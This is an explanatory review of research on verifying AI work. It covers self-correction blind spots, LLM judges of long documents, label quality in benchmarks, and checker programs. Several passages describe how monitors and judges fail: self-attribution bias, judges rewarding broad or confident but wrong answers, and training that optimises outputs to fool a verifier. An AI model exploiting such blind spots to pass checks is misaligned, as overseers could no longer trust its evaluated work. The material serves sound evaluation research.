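If models have particular trouble with their own errors, a different verifier might help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch, though the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites a finding from this research that adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could evidently find many of these errors but didn't check for them without that cue.

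The layout of the conversation can have a similar effect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models assess actions from four coding and tool-use datasets. The models missed more risky or incorrect actions when the action appeared as their own previous turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action didn't by itself cause the bias. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by running the check in a new conversation. Tests that use fixed examples may overstate how well a model will monitor itself in practice.

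In the study of coding agents, the reviewers did start afresh, and Kaddour and colleagues found that models didn't consistently favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own changes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Changing the reviewer altered the estimates but didn't remove the overconfidence.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science. Each model acting as a verifier was given a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about them, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. The solution came from the verifier itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

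They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

A verifier's gain is the improvement in accuracy if the model answering the questions keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. A verifier that makes more mistakes can have a higher gain. Suppose 60% of answers are correct. Verifier A accepts all the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so it is right 76% of the time and its gain is 11 percentage points. Verifier B accepts half of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so it is right 68% of the time, but its gain is 34 points.

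Models gained least from verifying their own answers, slightly more from verifying those of other models in the same family, and most from verifying those of models in other families. Stronger models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

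A model that can find its own errors may still gain little from self-verification, because it may have corrected some of them before it answered. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain in Qwen3's answers have often survived a first check.

Some of the advantage of verifying other model families may come from differences in strength. When a strong model verifies other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose errors may be easier to spot and whose accuracy leaves more room for improvement. Comparing verifiers on answers from equally accurate models would separate the effect of family from that of strength.

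None of the nine problem sets involved tools or long documents, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues leave multi-turn work to future research. Their results are a good reason to try a verifier from another family on the Lisbon booking or the bus report, but they don't show how much it would help. Two models from different families can still make the same mistake if both rely on the hotel's "request accepted" or on the same faulty brochure.

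## Can a judge assess a long document as a whole?

Checking claims one at a time misses some faults in the bus report. The report may omit the grid connection, contradict itself about battery life, or have nine pages of background and only one paragraph on the city's decision. A judge therefore also has to assess the report as a whole.

Tests of how well a model judges long documents cover two different tasks. In the first, the input is long. Suppose the council gives two models a 60,000-token file of bids and asks which bus has the longest warranty, and each model replies in one sentence. The judge has to find the warranty clauses and then only has to compare two sentences. In the second task, the output is long. The council asks a short question and receives a 10,000-token report. The judge has to weigh the whole text, because often no single passage settles the verdict. Success at the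 first task is weak evidence that a judge can do the second.

### Long inputs

LongRewardBench, a test from 2025, covers the first task. Each item has a long context and two responses, and the judge picks the better response. *To Jev or Not to Jev* compared four large general models with 14 decision models on a sample of 243 items, with inputs of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A decision model returns a probability for each of several fixed options in one step, without writing any text, which makes it fast and cheap to run.

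The table shows the percentage of correct choices for six of the judges. The breakdown by length leaves out items too long for Kev-4B, the smallest of the six. It also leaves out the longest group, which had only nine items left.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | All 243 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
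| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.6 lost little accuracy as the inputs grew. Kev-4B was about as accurate as the large models on the shortest inputs but not much better than guessing on the longer ones. Its overall score also counts as wrong 27 items that it couldn't process. Other small models had the same problem, including Clef-flash, which couldn't process 72 of the 243 items.

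Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of these judges on JudgeBench's short answers, at 94.7%, but on long inputs it was about ten points behind GPT-5.6. A developer therefore can't choose a judge for long inputs by its scores on short ones.

Models have generally become better at reading long inputs. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 published findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of these findings, that models have trouble with facts in the middle of a long context, had largely disappeared.

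### A benchmark of long outputs

The main evidence on the second task comes from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 instances with outputs that average about 9,250 tokens, compared with averages of 94 to 446 tokens in seven earlier benchmarks for judges. LongJudgeBench combines six human-labeled datasets from five scenarios.

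| Material | Outputs | Average tokens | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports as plain text | 200 | 18,013 | Three experts scored coverage, insight, readability and how well the report followed instructions |
| Research reports as Word files | 640 | 10,131 | Two annotators scored structure, presentation and bias |
| Scientific surveys | 164 | 28,758 | Two experts ranked four surveys of each topic, once for structure and once for content |
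| Creative writing | 526 | 3,509 | At least two of three annotators preferred the same text |
| Answer checking | 316 | 3,053 | Annotators decided whether a response matched a reference answer |
| Medical reviews | 120 | 4,764 | Eight annotators compared pairs of reviews for insight |

Output lengths vary widely around the overall average. The creative writing and answer checking datasets supply 43% of the outputs, and in each of them, half the outputs have fewer than about 2,200 tokens.

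The reports in Word files are closest to the bus report. Chen and colleagues made this dataset because the existing one had only Chinese reports, with their tables and figures missing. Four commercial systems answered 40 tasks, each with four styles of prompt. One style was meant to produce reports that looked authoritative but had hidden flaws in their logic. The annotators didn't check every fact, so their scores mainly reflect how well each report was organised, presented and argued.

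The judges were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, and Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode. Each judged the outputs with no help, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both. Across the 32 combinations of judge and setting, average agreement with the human labels was 56.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%. The best was Qwen3-Max with a reference, at 67.4%. Scores with a reference exclude creative writing, which has no suitable references.

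Long-form RewardBench, which Hui Huang and colleagues also published in 2026, tests reward models on pairs of longer responses, averaging about 3,000 tokens each. Chen and colleagues object that a language model judge produced most of its labels. If that judge overrates reports with broad coverage, another judge with the same weakness will score well for repeating the mistake. Chen and colleagues have a competing benchmark to promote, but human labels do avoid this problem.

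### Why 50% is not always the level of chance

Chen and colleagues compare the average of 56.4% with a random baseline of 50%. That baseline is exact only when the judge and the experts must each choose between two outputs and cannot call a tie.

For research reports, the judge scores each report separately. The researchers then take every pair of reports on the same question and check whether the judge and the experts gave the higher score to the same one. A tie in the judge's scores counts as correct only if the experts' scores also tie. Suppose the experts' average scores for two bus reports are 7.4 and 7.6, and the judge gives both an 8. This pair counts as incorrect, just as it would if the judge had given the worse report a higher score.

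The effect on the baseline is easy to calculate. Let t be the share of pairs on which the judge's scores tie, and r the share on which the experts' scores tie. If the judge's scores have nothing to do with quality, its expected result is

t × r + (1 − t) × (1 − r) / 2.

Without ties, this is 50%. If the judge's scores tie on 30% of pairs and the experts' never do, it falls to 35%.

Ties probably explain why some results look worse than guessing. GPT-4o mini agreed with the annotators on only 35.4% of pairs of Word reports when it judged without help, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with theirs, where 0 would mean no relationship. This correlation was positive for the Word reports in all 32 combinations, although it never exceeded 0.38. The judges' average agreement of 44.6% on these reports is therefore poor, but not worse than guessing.

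Some low scores do reflect bad judgment. When GPT-5.2 ranked surveys by content, its rankings correlated negatively with the experts' rankings in all four settings, so it tended to prefer the surveys that the experts ranked lower.

Answer checking has a different baseline, because a judge could beat 50% by always giving the more common of the two labels. The benchmark also counts a missing verdict as wrong. Some judges gave no verdict because the prompt was too long for them, and others refused to score certain reports on criminal law.

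Which judge ranks first depends on the measure. On reports and surveys, Qwen3-32B with a rubric and without thinking had the highest average rank correlation. The judge with the highest agreement was a much larger model.

### Where rubrics and references helped

The next table averages the published agreement rates over the eight judges.

| Material | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
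| Research reports as plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports as Word files | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Answer checking | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

References helped most with answer checking, where agreement rose from 55% to 82%. The right verdict in that dataset depends on whether the response matches the reference answer, so a reference lets the judge compare two answers instead of solving a problem on which strong models disagreed. The task is like the Suez Canal question with a few thousand tokens of reasoning attached, so it hardly tests whether a judge can assess a document as a whole. Yet answer checking accounts for about three quarters of the average improvement from references, while references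 made almost no difference on the Word reports.

Rubrics helped most with the plain-text research reports, where agreement rose from 55% to 71%. The experts who scored these reports agreed with each other only 68% of the time. The 71% and 68% figures may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that a judge with a rubric is close to the experts on this dataset, and that part of the remaining error comes from the experts' disagreement about what makes a good report.

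On medical reviews, agreement fell from 52% to 48% with a rubric. The dataset has only 90 comparisons, so this drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rubric helped. On surveys, rubrics improved the judges' verdicts on structure but worsened their verdicts on content.

For the structure of surveys, a rubric or a reference alone raised agreement by six or seven points, but with both, agreement fell below the level with neither. The size of the prompt may be part of the reason. Four surveys average about 115,000 tokens in total, before the reference and the rubric are added, and Chen and colleagues report that judges ran out of space mostly when a prompt combined the surveys, the reference and the rubric.

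### Length, thinking and order

Judges' agreement fell with document length on some tasks but not on others. Chen and colleagues tested four of the stronger judges, without rubrics or references, and divided each dataset into four equal groups by length. Agreement generally fell with length on Word reports, surveys and answer checking. On plain-text reports it was highest in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and there was no consistent pattern on medical reviews. Length may not have caused the declines, since harder problems tend to get longer answers.

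Turning on thinking mode had mixed effects too. Qwen3-32B improved from 38.0% to 46.4% on Word reports and from 61.1% to 63.8% on creative writing, but its overall average fell from 57.6% to 52.5%. This is a single model from 2025, so the result may not apply to newer models with better reasoning.

Some judges also changed their verdict when the two texts swapped places. On creative writing, GPT-4o mini chose the same position in both orders in 78.7% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0% and Kimi-K2.6 in 10.6%. On medical reviews, GPT-5.2 was the least consistent, at 55.6%.

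A consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one. Kimi agreed with the human preferences on creative writing 55.9% of the time and DeepSeek 58.4%. A judge that picks the same position both times is right exactly once, so it scores 50% on those pairs. If DeepSeek never called a tie, its accuracy a on the remaining 38% of pairs follows from

0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × a = 0.584,

which gives a of about 0.72. The same calculation for Kimi gives 0.57. Discarding verdicts that change with the order would therefore make DeepSeek considerably more accurate, at the cost of most of its verdicts, but would barely help Kimi.

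Newer models are much more consistent, at least on short answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, swapping the order of the two answers changed 1.4% of the JudgeBench verdicts of GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 2.6% of those of Claude Opus 5.5. It changed 29.3% of the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, which judged without reasoning. JudgeBench answers are only a few hundred tokens long, so a developer comparing two reports should still run the comparison in both orders.

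### Broad coverage of the wrong question

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a judge rated an answer too highly because it was broad. A user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst with Gaussian, a chemistry program, but didn't know which way the molecule was facing and so didn't know which direction the field should have. The answer, about 12,000 tokens long, explained Gaussian's electric field commands at length, discussed another program and covered general background. It had only a few sentences on the main difficulty, the unknown orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

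In a second case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a recent method for sending data between programs. The 14,000-token answer mostly described a different streaming method used in Anthropic's Messages API. Qwen3-Max treated the two methods as the same and scored the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

A judge that gives every report three extra points would still rank them correctly, so the gaps between the scores don't by themselves prove bad judgment. The more serious problem is that the judge overlooked what was wrong with each answer. A claim-by-claim check might miss it too, since every sentence about Gaussian's commands could be true.

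Judges have a related weakness on shorter answers. On RM-Bench, 13 of the 14 decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* were 15 to 33 percentage points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was. Queen and Zou found that newer judges still prefer longer answers, but less strongly than older ones did. Judges' preference for their own output has become stronger.

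A judge might avoid the mistake in the chemistry case if it first had to identify the user's main question and find the passages that answer it. A rubric can require this, which may be one reason rubrics helped with research reports. Whoever writes the rubric must then know enough chemistry to recognise that the unknown orientation is the main difficulty.

### Expert judgment on shorter documents

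If judges lack an expert's sense of what matters, they should also have trouble with documents that are easy to read in full. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests models as judges of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from questions based on human proposals of about 700 words. The judge sees two of the model's proposals and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred.

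The labels came from ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field:

1. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were.
2. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept a comparison only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.
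4. They limited each proposal to ten comparisons, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other pair only 53% of the time. Discussion and the confidence filter raised agreement to 68%, and it was about 77% on the final benchmark. The human score therefore applies to clear cases rather than research proposals in general. Disagreements often arose because researchers had different expectations about what would work (23% of cases) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

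Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The others all scored within the range that guessing could produce, about 40% to 60% with 92 pairs. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

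Some errors arose because models gave too much weight to the question that had prompted the proposals, whereas the judge in the chemistry case gave the user's question too little. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. Yet this consideration drove 42% of the models' written justifications when both proposals came from the same question, compared with 5% when they came from different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, although only 18 pairs shared a question. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

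A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web. The researchers might have changed some labels if they'd had more time, and a model with access to earlier papers might have noticed that a proposal had already been tried.

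## What can serve as the standard for the checker?

Researchers measure a verifier's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels they treat as correct, so errors in the labels can make a verifier look worse or better than it is. If 10% of a benchmark's yes-or-no labels are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 90%, while one that repeats all the labellers' mistakes scores 100%. Labels come from experts, programs or other models, and researchers have found errors in all three.

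### How often experts are right

*DeepFact*, from March 2026, tested whether experts can reliably label claims in research reports. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, AI research systems wrote reports answering them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers selected 40 claims from each chosen report for importance and risk of error, and the student labelled them.

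About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. For example, they changed "about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300 in one sentence, and swapped the findings of two studies in another.

Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims in the test set. Of these claims, 120 were false, so rejecting all 143 would have scored 84%. The totals imply that the experts caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. These errors were meant to be hard to spot, so the experts' labels on ordinary claims may be more accurate than 60.8%.

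How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people are chosen, so a claim of agreement means little unless it specifies them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the gap.

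### Labels that a verifier can challenge

*DeepFact* proposes treating expert labels as a first draft that verifiers can help to correct. Its procedure, called Audit-then-Score, has four steps:

1. Experts label the claims without help.
2. A verifier checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another AI agent, compares this evidence with the reasons for the existing label. The label changes only if the new case is stronger.
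4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels.

In the main study, the experts audited challenges to their own labels over three rounds.

| Round | Verifier making the challenges | Label accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 |
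| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the three audit rounds together took about a third of the experts' time.

The first audit shows why the procedure works. SmolAgents was right on about 73% of the hidden claims and the experts on 61%, but the audited labels were right on 80%. Experts changed their label in about 80% of the cases where they were wrong and the verifier was right, and kept it in about 83% of the cases where they were right and the verifier was wrong.

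The expert and the verifier were both wrong on another 11% of the hidden claims, and the audit corrected none of these errors. Only a disagreement triggers an audit, so a mistake they share can remain until a different verifier challenges it.

### How DeepFact-Eval checks a claim

DeepFact-Eval, the verifier used in the last two rounds, was developed by the same team. It begins by reading the whole report to establish what the claim means in context, and then:

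1. It writes several search queries to cover the relevant literature.
2. It retrieves documents and has a model summarise them.
3. It asks detailed questions about each document, to find facts that the summary left out.
4. It gives a verdict with reasons, or searches once more if the evidence is insufficient.

The table compares it with other methods on the test set. All of them used GPT-4.1 unless the table names another model.

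| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | not given |

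The four cheap methods rely on search snippets and often reject true claims. They do slightly worse than a verifier that accepted everything would, since the evidence supports about 60% of the test claims. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted 99% of the supported claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. At these prices, checking the bus report's 200 claims would cost $232 one at a time, or $42 in groups of ten.

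### Whether the revised labels favour the verifier

The comparison may be biased towards DeepFact-Eval. Each of its successful challenges changed a label to match its own verdict, and SmolAgents was the only other method used to challenge labels. The researchers held no further rounds because no other method beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. But a weaker verifier can still be right about particular claims. SmolAgents was much less accurate, yet its challenges corrected 22% of the labels on hidden claims.

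Results on other datasets provide some independent evidence. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench and 55% in a sample from ExpertQA. After having the disagreements re-examined, the researchers raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% on SciFact and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Many of the disputed labels seem to be wrong. In 12 of the 29 disagreements on SciFact, for instance, the dataset's own evidence didn't support its label. However, nobody re-examined the labels that DeepFact-Eval agreed with, so this check could only raise its score.

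The researchers describe several safeguards against bias:

- The hidden claims have known answers that don't depend on any verifier, so a fall in accuracy on them would reveal that the labels were getting worse.
- The experts weren't told how good each verifier was, and knew that both its verdicts and their own could be wrong.
- Each label comes with its reasons, and each published score must name the version of the benchmark.
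- In future updates, AI agents will do most of the auditing. Once they have changed more than 5% of the labels, experts will audit the benchmark again.

The experts also relabelled the ordinary claims about a month later, and 92.7% of their labels stayed the same. They could see the verifiers' verdicts and reasons as they did so, so the verifiers may have influenced them. The human labels used to test the Universal Verifier have a similar weakness. A more direct safeguard would be to let every competing verifier challenge the labels before scoring any verifier.

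### Programs as the standard

A checking program rejects valid work when it requires something the task doesn't, and accepts invalid work when it leaves out something the task requires. Both errors are common even in well-known benchmarks. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues describe both errors in SWE-bench. In one screening, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% because the tests could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those that passed, but a later audit found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong solutions. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, Dong and colleagues found that five of 23 recorded failures were actually successes. The program that accepted the faulty eigenvalue code made the opposite error.

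Models can also write checking programs, but these have the same faults. In *Veritas*, a model writes the checker before seeing any attempt at the task. Its checkers agreed with the official verdicts at κ = 0.79 on τ²-bench but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. When they were wrong, they had mostly rejected correct solutions.

*VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 model-written checkers that had rejected valid solutions, and found that the model's own tests hadn't exposed the faults. The model delivered eight of the checkers before any test of a correct solution had passed. It had tested the other eight only on solutions that the faulty rule happened to allow. The researchers chose these 16 because they had failed, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

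Developers can find many of these faults by running the program on work of known quality. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, requires its checkers to accept the reference solution, accept other valid solutions where they exist, and reject flawed ones. After repairs, the checkers accepted all 96 reference solutions and all 85 alternatives in the audit. But the flawed submissions were easy to reject because they were empty or contained only a report without the required files. Zhang and colleagues use a harder test on some benchmarks, in which they remove one check from the program at a time. If every sample solution still gets the same verdict, the samples can't show whether that check works.

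Even a formal specification, which states mathematically what a program must do, can be wrong. *Vero* (2026) lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that the benchmark is faulty, for example because no program could satisfy one of its requirements. As in Audit-then-Score, the system under test can challenge the standard, but here a proof checker decides whether the challenge is valid.

### Models as the standard

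Labels from models are inexpensive, but testing one judge against another judge's labels is circular, because a mistake that both make counts as a correct answer. In Long-form RewardBench, a judge produced most of the labels. AJ-Bench used model votes for some labels and had people correct others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the use of a judge model's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same error. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. Such a standard is therefore least useful for measuring systems better than the judge.

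Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. As a rough rule, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and ρ = 0.44, the result is about two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel like this, in which the best single judge did better than the majority vote.

Choosing judges of different kinds is not enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models and found that the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers say that either shared training or unstated conventions among the human labelers could explain this. If the conventions are the cause, some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable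 verdicts.

### Writing the checker before improving the agent

Two projects from late 2026 try to improve agents on tasks that come without a hand-written checker. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, have models write the checker first:

1. From the instructions and the starting files, a model describes possible end results. Some are correct, some are clearly wrong and some are near-misses. A model then writes a program that must tell them apart.
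2. The program is frozen, and its scores guide a search for better instructions for the agent.
3. If the program accepts a result that is actually wrong, a model compares that result with a good one from a stronger agent. It turns the difference into new test cases and revises the program, which must still give the right verdict on all the earlier cases.

The main experiment used 30 file-handling tasks from MCPMark, whose official scripts served as the outside standard. The generated programs agreed with the official scripts on all 141 invented end results. Claude had written both the invented results and the programs, so they could have the same gaps. On 122 results that agents later produced, the programs agreed with the scripts 92.6% of the time, accepting three wrong results and rejecting six correct ones.

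Even so, the programs were good enough to guide the search. The number of tasks solved, according to the official scripts, rose from 6 to 18 with GLM-5.2 and from 27 to 30 with Claude. The researchers didn't compare the method with an equal number of unguided attempts, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts.

One task was to copy a directory structure and put a placeholder file in each empty folder. The generated program checked only five of the eight folders, so it passed a result in which the other three had no placeholder. Step 3 repaired this program and the two others that had accepted wrong results, but GLM-5.2 then solved only one of the three tasks.

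The method did less well on database tasks. It produced programs for 18 of 21 tasks, and 15 of the programs were accurate enough to use. Twelve of those 15 tasks were ones neither agent could solve, so a usable checker was not enough.

Li, Yuksel and colleagues never used the official scripts to guide the search directly, but they did use them to choose which programs were good enough to use, find the three false acceptances and confirm the good results used in the repairs. They also considered finding false acceptances without the scripts, by flagging every accepted result from the weaker agent that differed from the stronger agent's. This would have caught all three errors but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

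### Improving the agent and the evaluator together

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, use no benchmark scores or reference answers while the agent is working. The method has an actor that does the task and an evaluator that inspects the results with tools. Both run on the same model, whose weights stay fixed, but each has its own instructions, which the method revises over three rounds:

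1. The actor makes two attempts in each round. From the second round on, one attempt can use proposed new instructions.
2. The evaluator opens the files or application records and notes which requirements the attempts have met.
3. A reviewer compares the reports from the current evaluator and any proposed replacement. The replacement takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report in both orders of presentation.
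4. The evaluator's findings determine which attempt to keep. The actor's new instructions are kept only if the attempt that used them clearly wins.

In one marketing task, the actor failed to open a spreadsheet of contacts in both initial attempts. The evaluator found another way to read it, and that method became part of the actor's instructions. In the next attempt, the actor sent the required emails.

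The table shows the share of tasks passed, except for GDPval, where it shows the average rubric score. The last column comes from a different search method that had access to the benchmark's scores while running.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Best other method without outside feedback | Verify by Doing | Search with benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 22.3% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 42.6% |
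| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 35.1% | 45.4% | 49.5% | 56.4% |
| GDPval (professional documents) | 70.8% | 80.1% | 82.4% | 83.6% |

*Verify by Doing* had the best result on all three benchmarks among the methods without outside feedback. On AutomationBench, the pass rate fell to 34.3% when the evaluator could only read records of the attempts, and to 35.4% when its instructions couldn't change. In a separate test, the improved evaluators chose from six existing attempts per task and reached 35.8%, compared with 31.2% for the original evaluator. Part of the benefit therefore comes from recognising good work the agent has already done.

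The evaluator also made mistakes that nothing inside the system caught. In a finance task, the selected report was correct after two rounds. In the third round, the evaluator mistook the time a file was saved for the report's business date. It then put all six invoices in the oldest overdue category and replaced the correct report with a wrong one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the actor, evaluator and reviewer may misread evidence in the same way.

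These results show that an agent can improve without an outside standard while it works, as long as it can inspect its results. They don't refute the need for an outside standard, though. The researchers know that the agent improved, and that it failed on the finance task, only because they scored the results afterwards with the official checks. The search that used benchmark scores also did better on all three benchmarks. Even the outside standard was partly a model, since GPT-5.6 graded the GDPval documents using official rubrics and expert examples.

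### When outputs change to suit the verifier

Researchers usually measure a verifier's accuracy on outputs that weren't optimised to score well with it. Training a model on these verdicts changes the outputs that the verifier must check. Suppose a judge of research reports treats a confident tone as good evidence, but only one ordinary report in a hundred is both wrong and confident enough to pass. The judge will look accurate in tests. But if its scores become the reward, training favours every feature that raises them, including the confident tone, so confident but wrong reports can become common. The accuracy measured in tests then no longer applies, even though the judge hasn't changed.

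Adapting an agent's instructions can create similar pressure. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, one method with a fixed evaluator accepted 240 changes that made results worse and 198 that made them better. Besides the test they ran before training, developers therefore need new trusted labels for the outputs the model produces afterward.

### Work that people cannot fully check

Those labels are harder to get when the work is too difficult for people to judge. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this the post-comprehension regime, in which people can't reliably write hard enough questions, confirm the reference answers or assess a complete solution. They also can't tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

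Their February 2026 paper proposes a weaker standard, called critique-resilient correctness. An answer counts as correct if no critic can demonstrate a specific error in it within a fixed budget. A person who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step doesn't follow from the last. The procedure works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults in both, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
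2. Another model answers the question. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or identifies a specific error or gap in it.
3. If there is an objection, the two models can debate it. Other models then vote on whether it is valid, and people decide if the vote isn't unanimous. They rule only on the objection, not on the whole answer.

A version of the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into rankings. The probability that an answer survives is

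1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)),

where β is the strength of the answering model, α is the question writer's ability to set hard questions and find errors, and δ adjusts for the difficulty of the particular question. Nobody has to judge the difficulty in advance.

Marro and colleagues tested the method with eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions and produced 2,464 answers to each other's questions. People with master's degrees or doctorates spent about 90 hours settling disputes. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in three mathematics competitions.

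To simulate people judging systems more capable than themselves, the researchers also had weak models settle the disputes. The ranking barely changed even when GPT-3.5 settled them (rank correlation of at least 0.98). This is encouraging, but the eight models differed greatly in ability, so their ranking could stay much the same even if a fair number of rulings were wrong.

An upheld objection shows that an answer is wrong if the ruling is sound, but an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Among 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 judged 160 incompatible. If those judgments are correct, at least one answer in each of the 160 pairs is wrong. Such conflicts were rare between the strongest models, but strong models can agree on a wrong answer.

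The method also requires errors that a critic can point to and a person can check. In the bus report, a critic could identify the missing grid connection, and an engineer could confirm that the depot needs one. Marro and colleagues caution against extending the method to areas such as policy analysis, where people dispute what counts as correct. How much the city should pay for cleaner air is a question of this kind.
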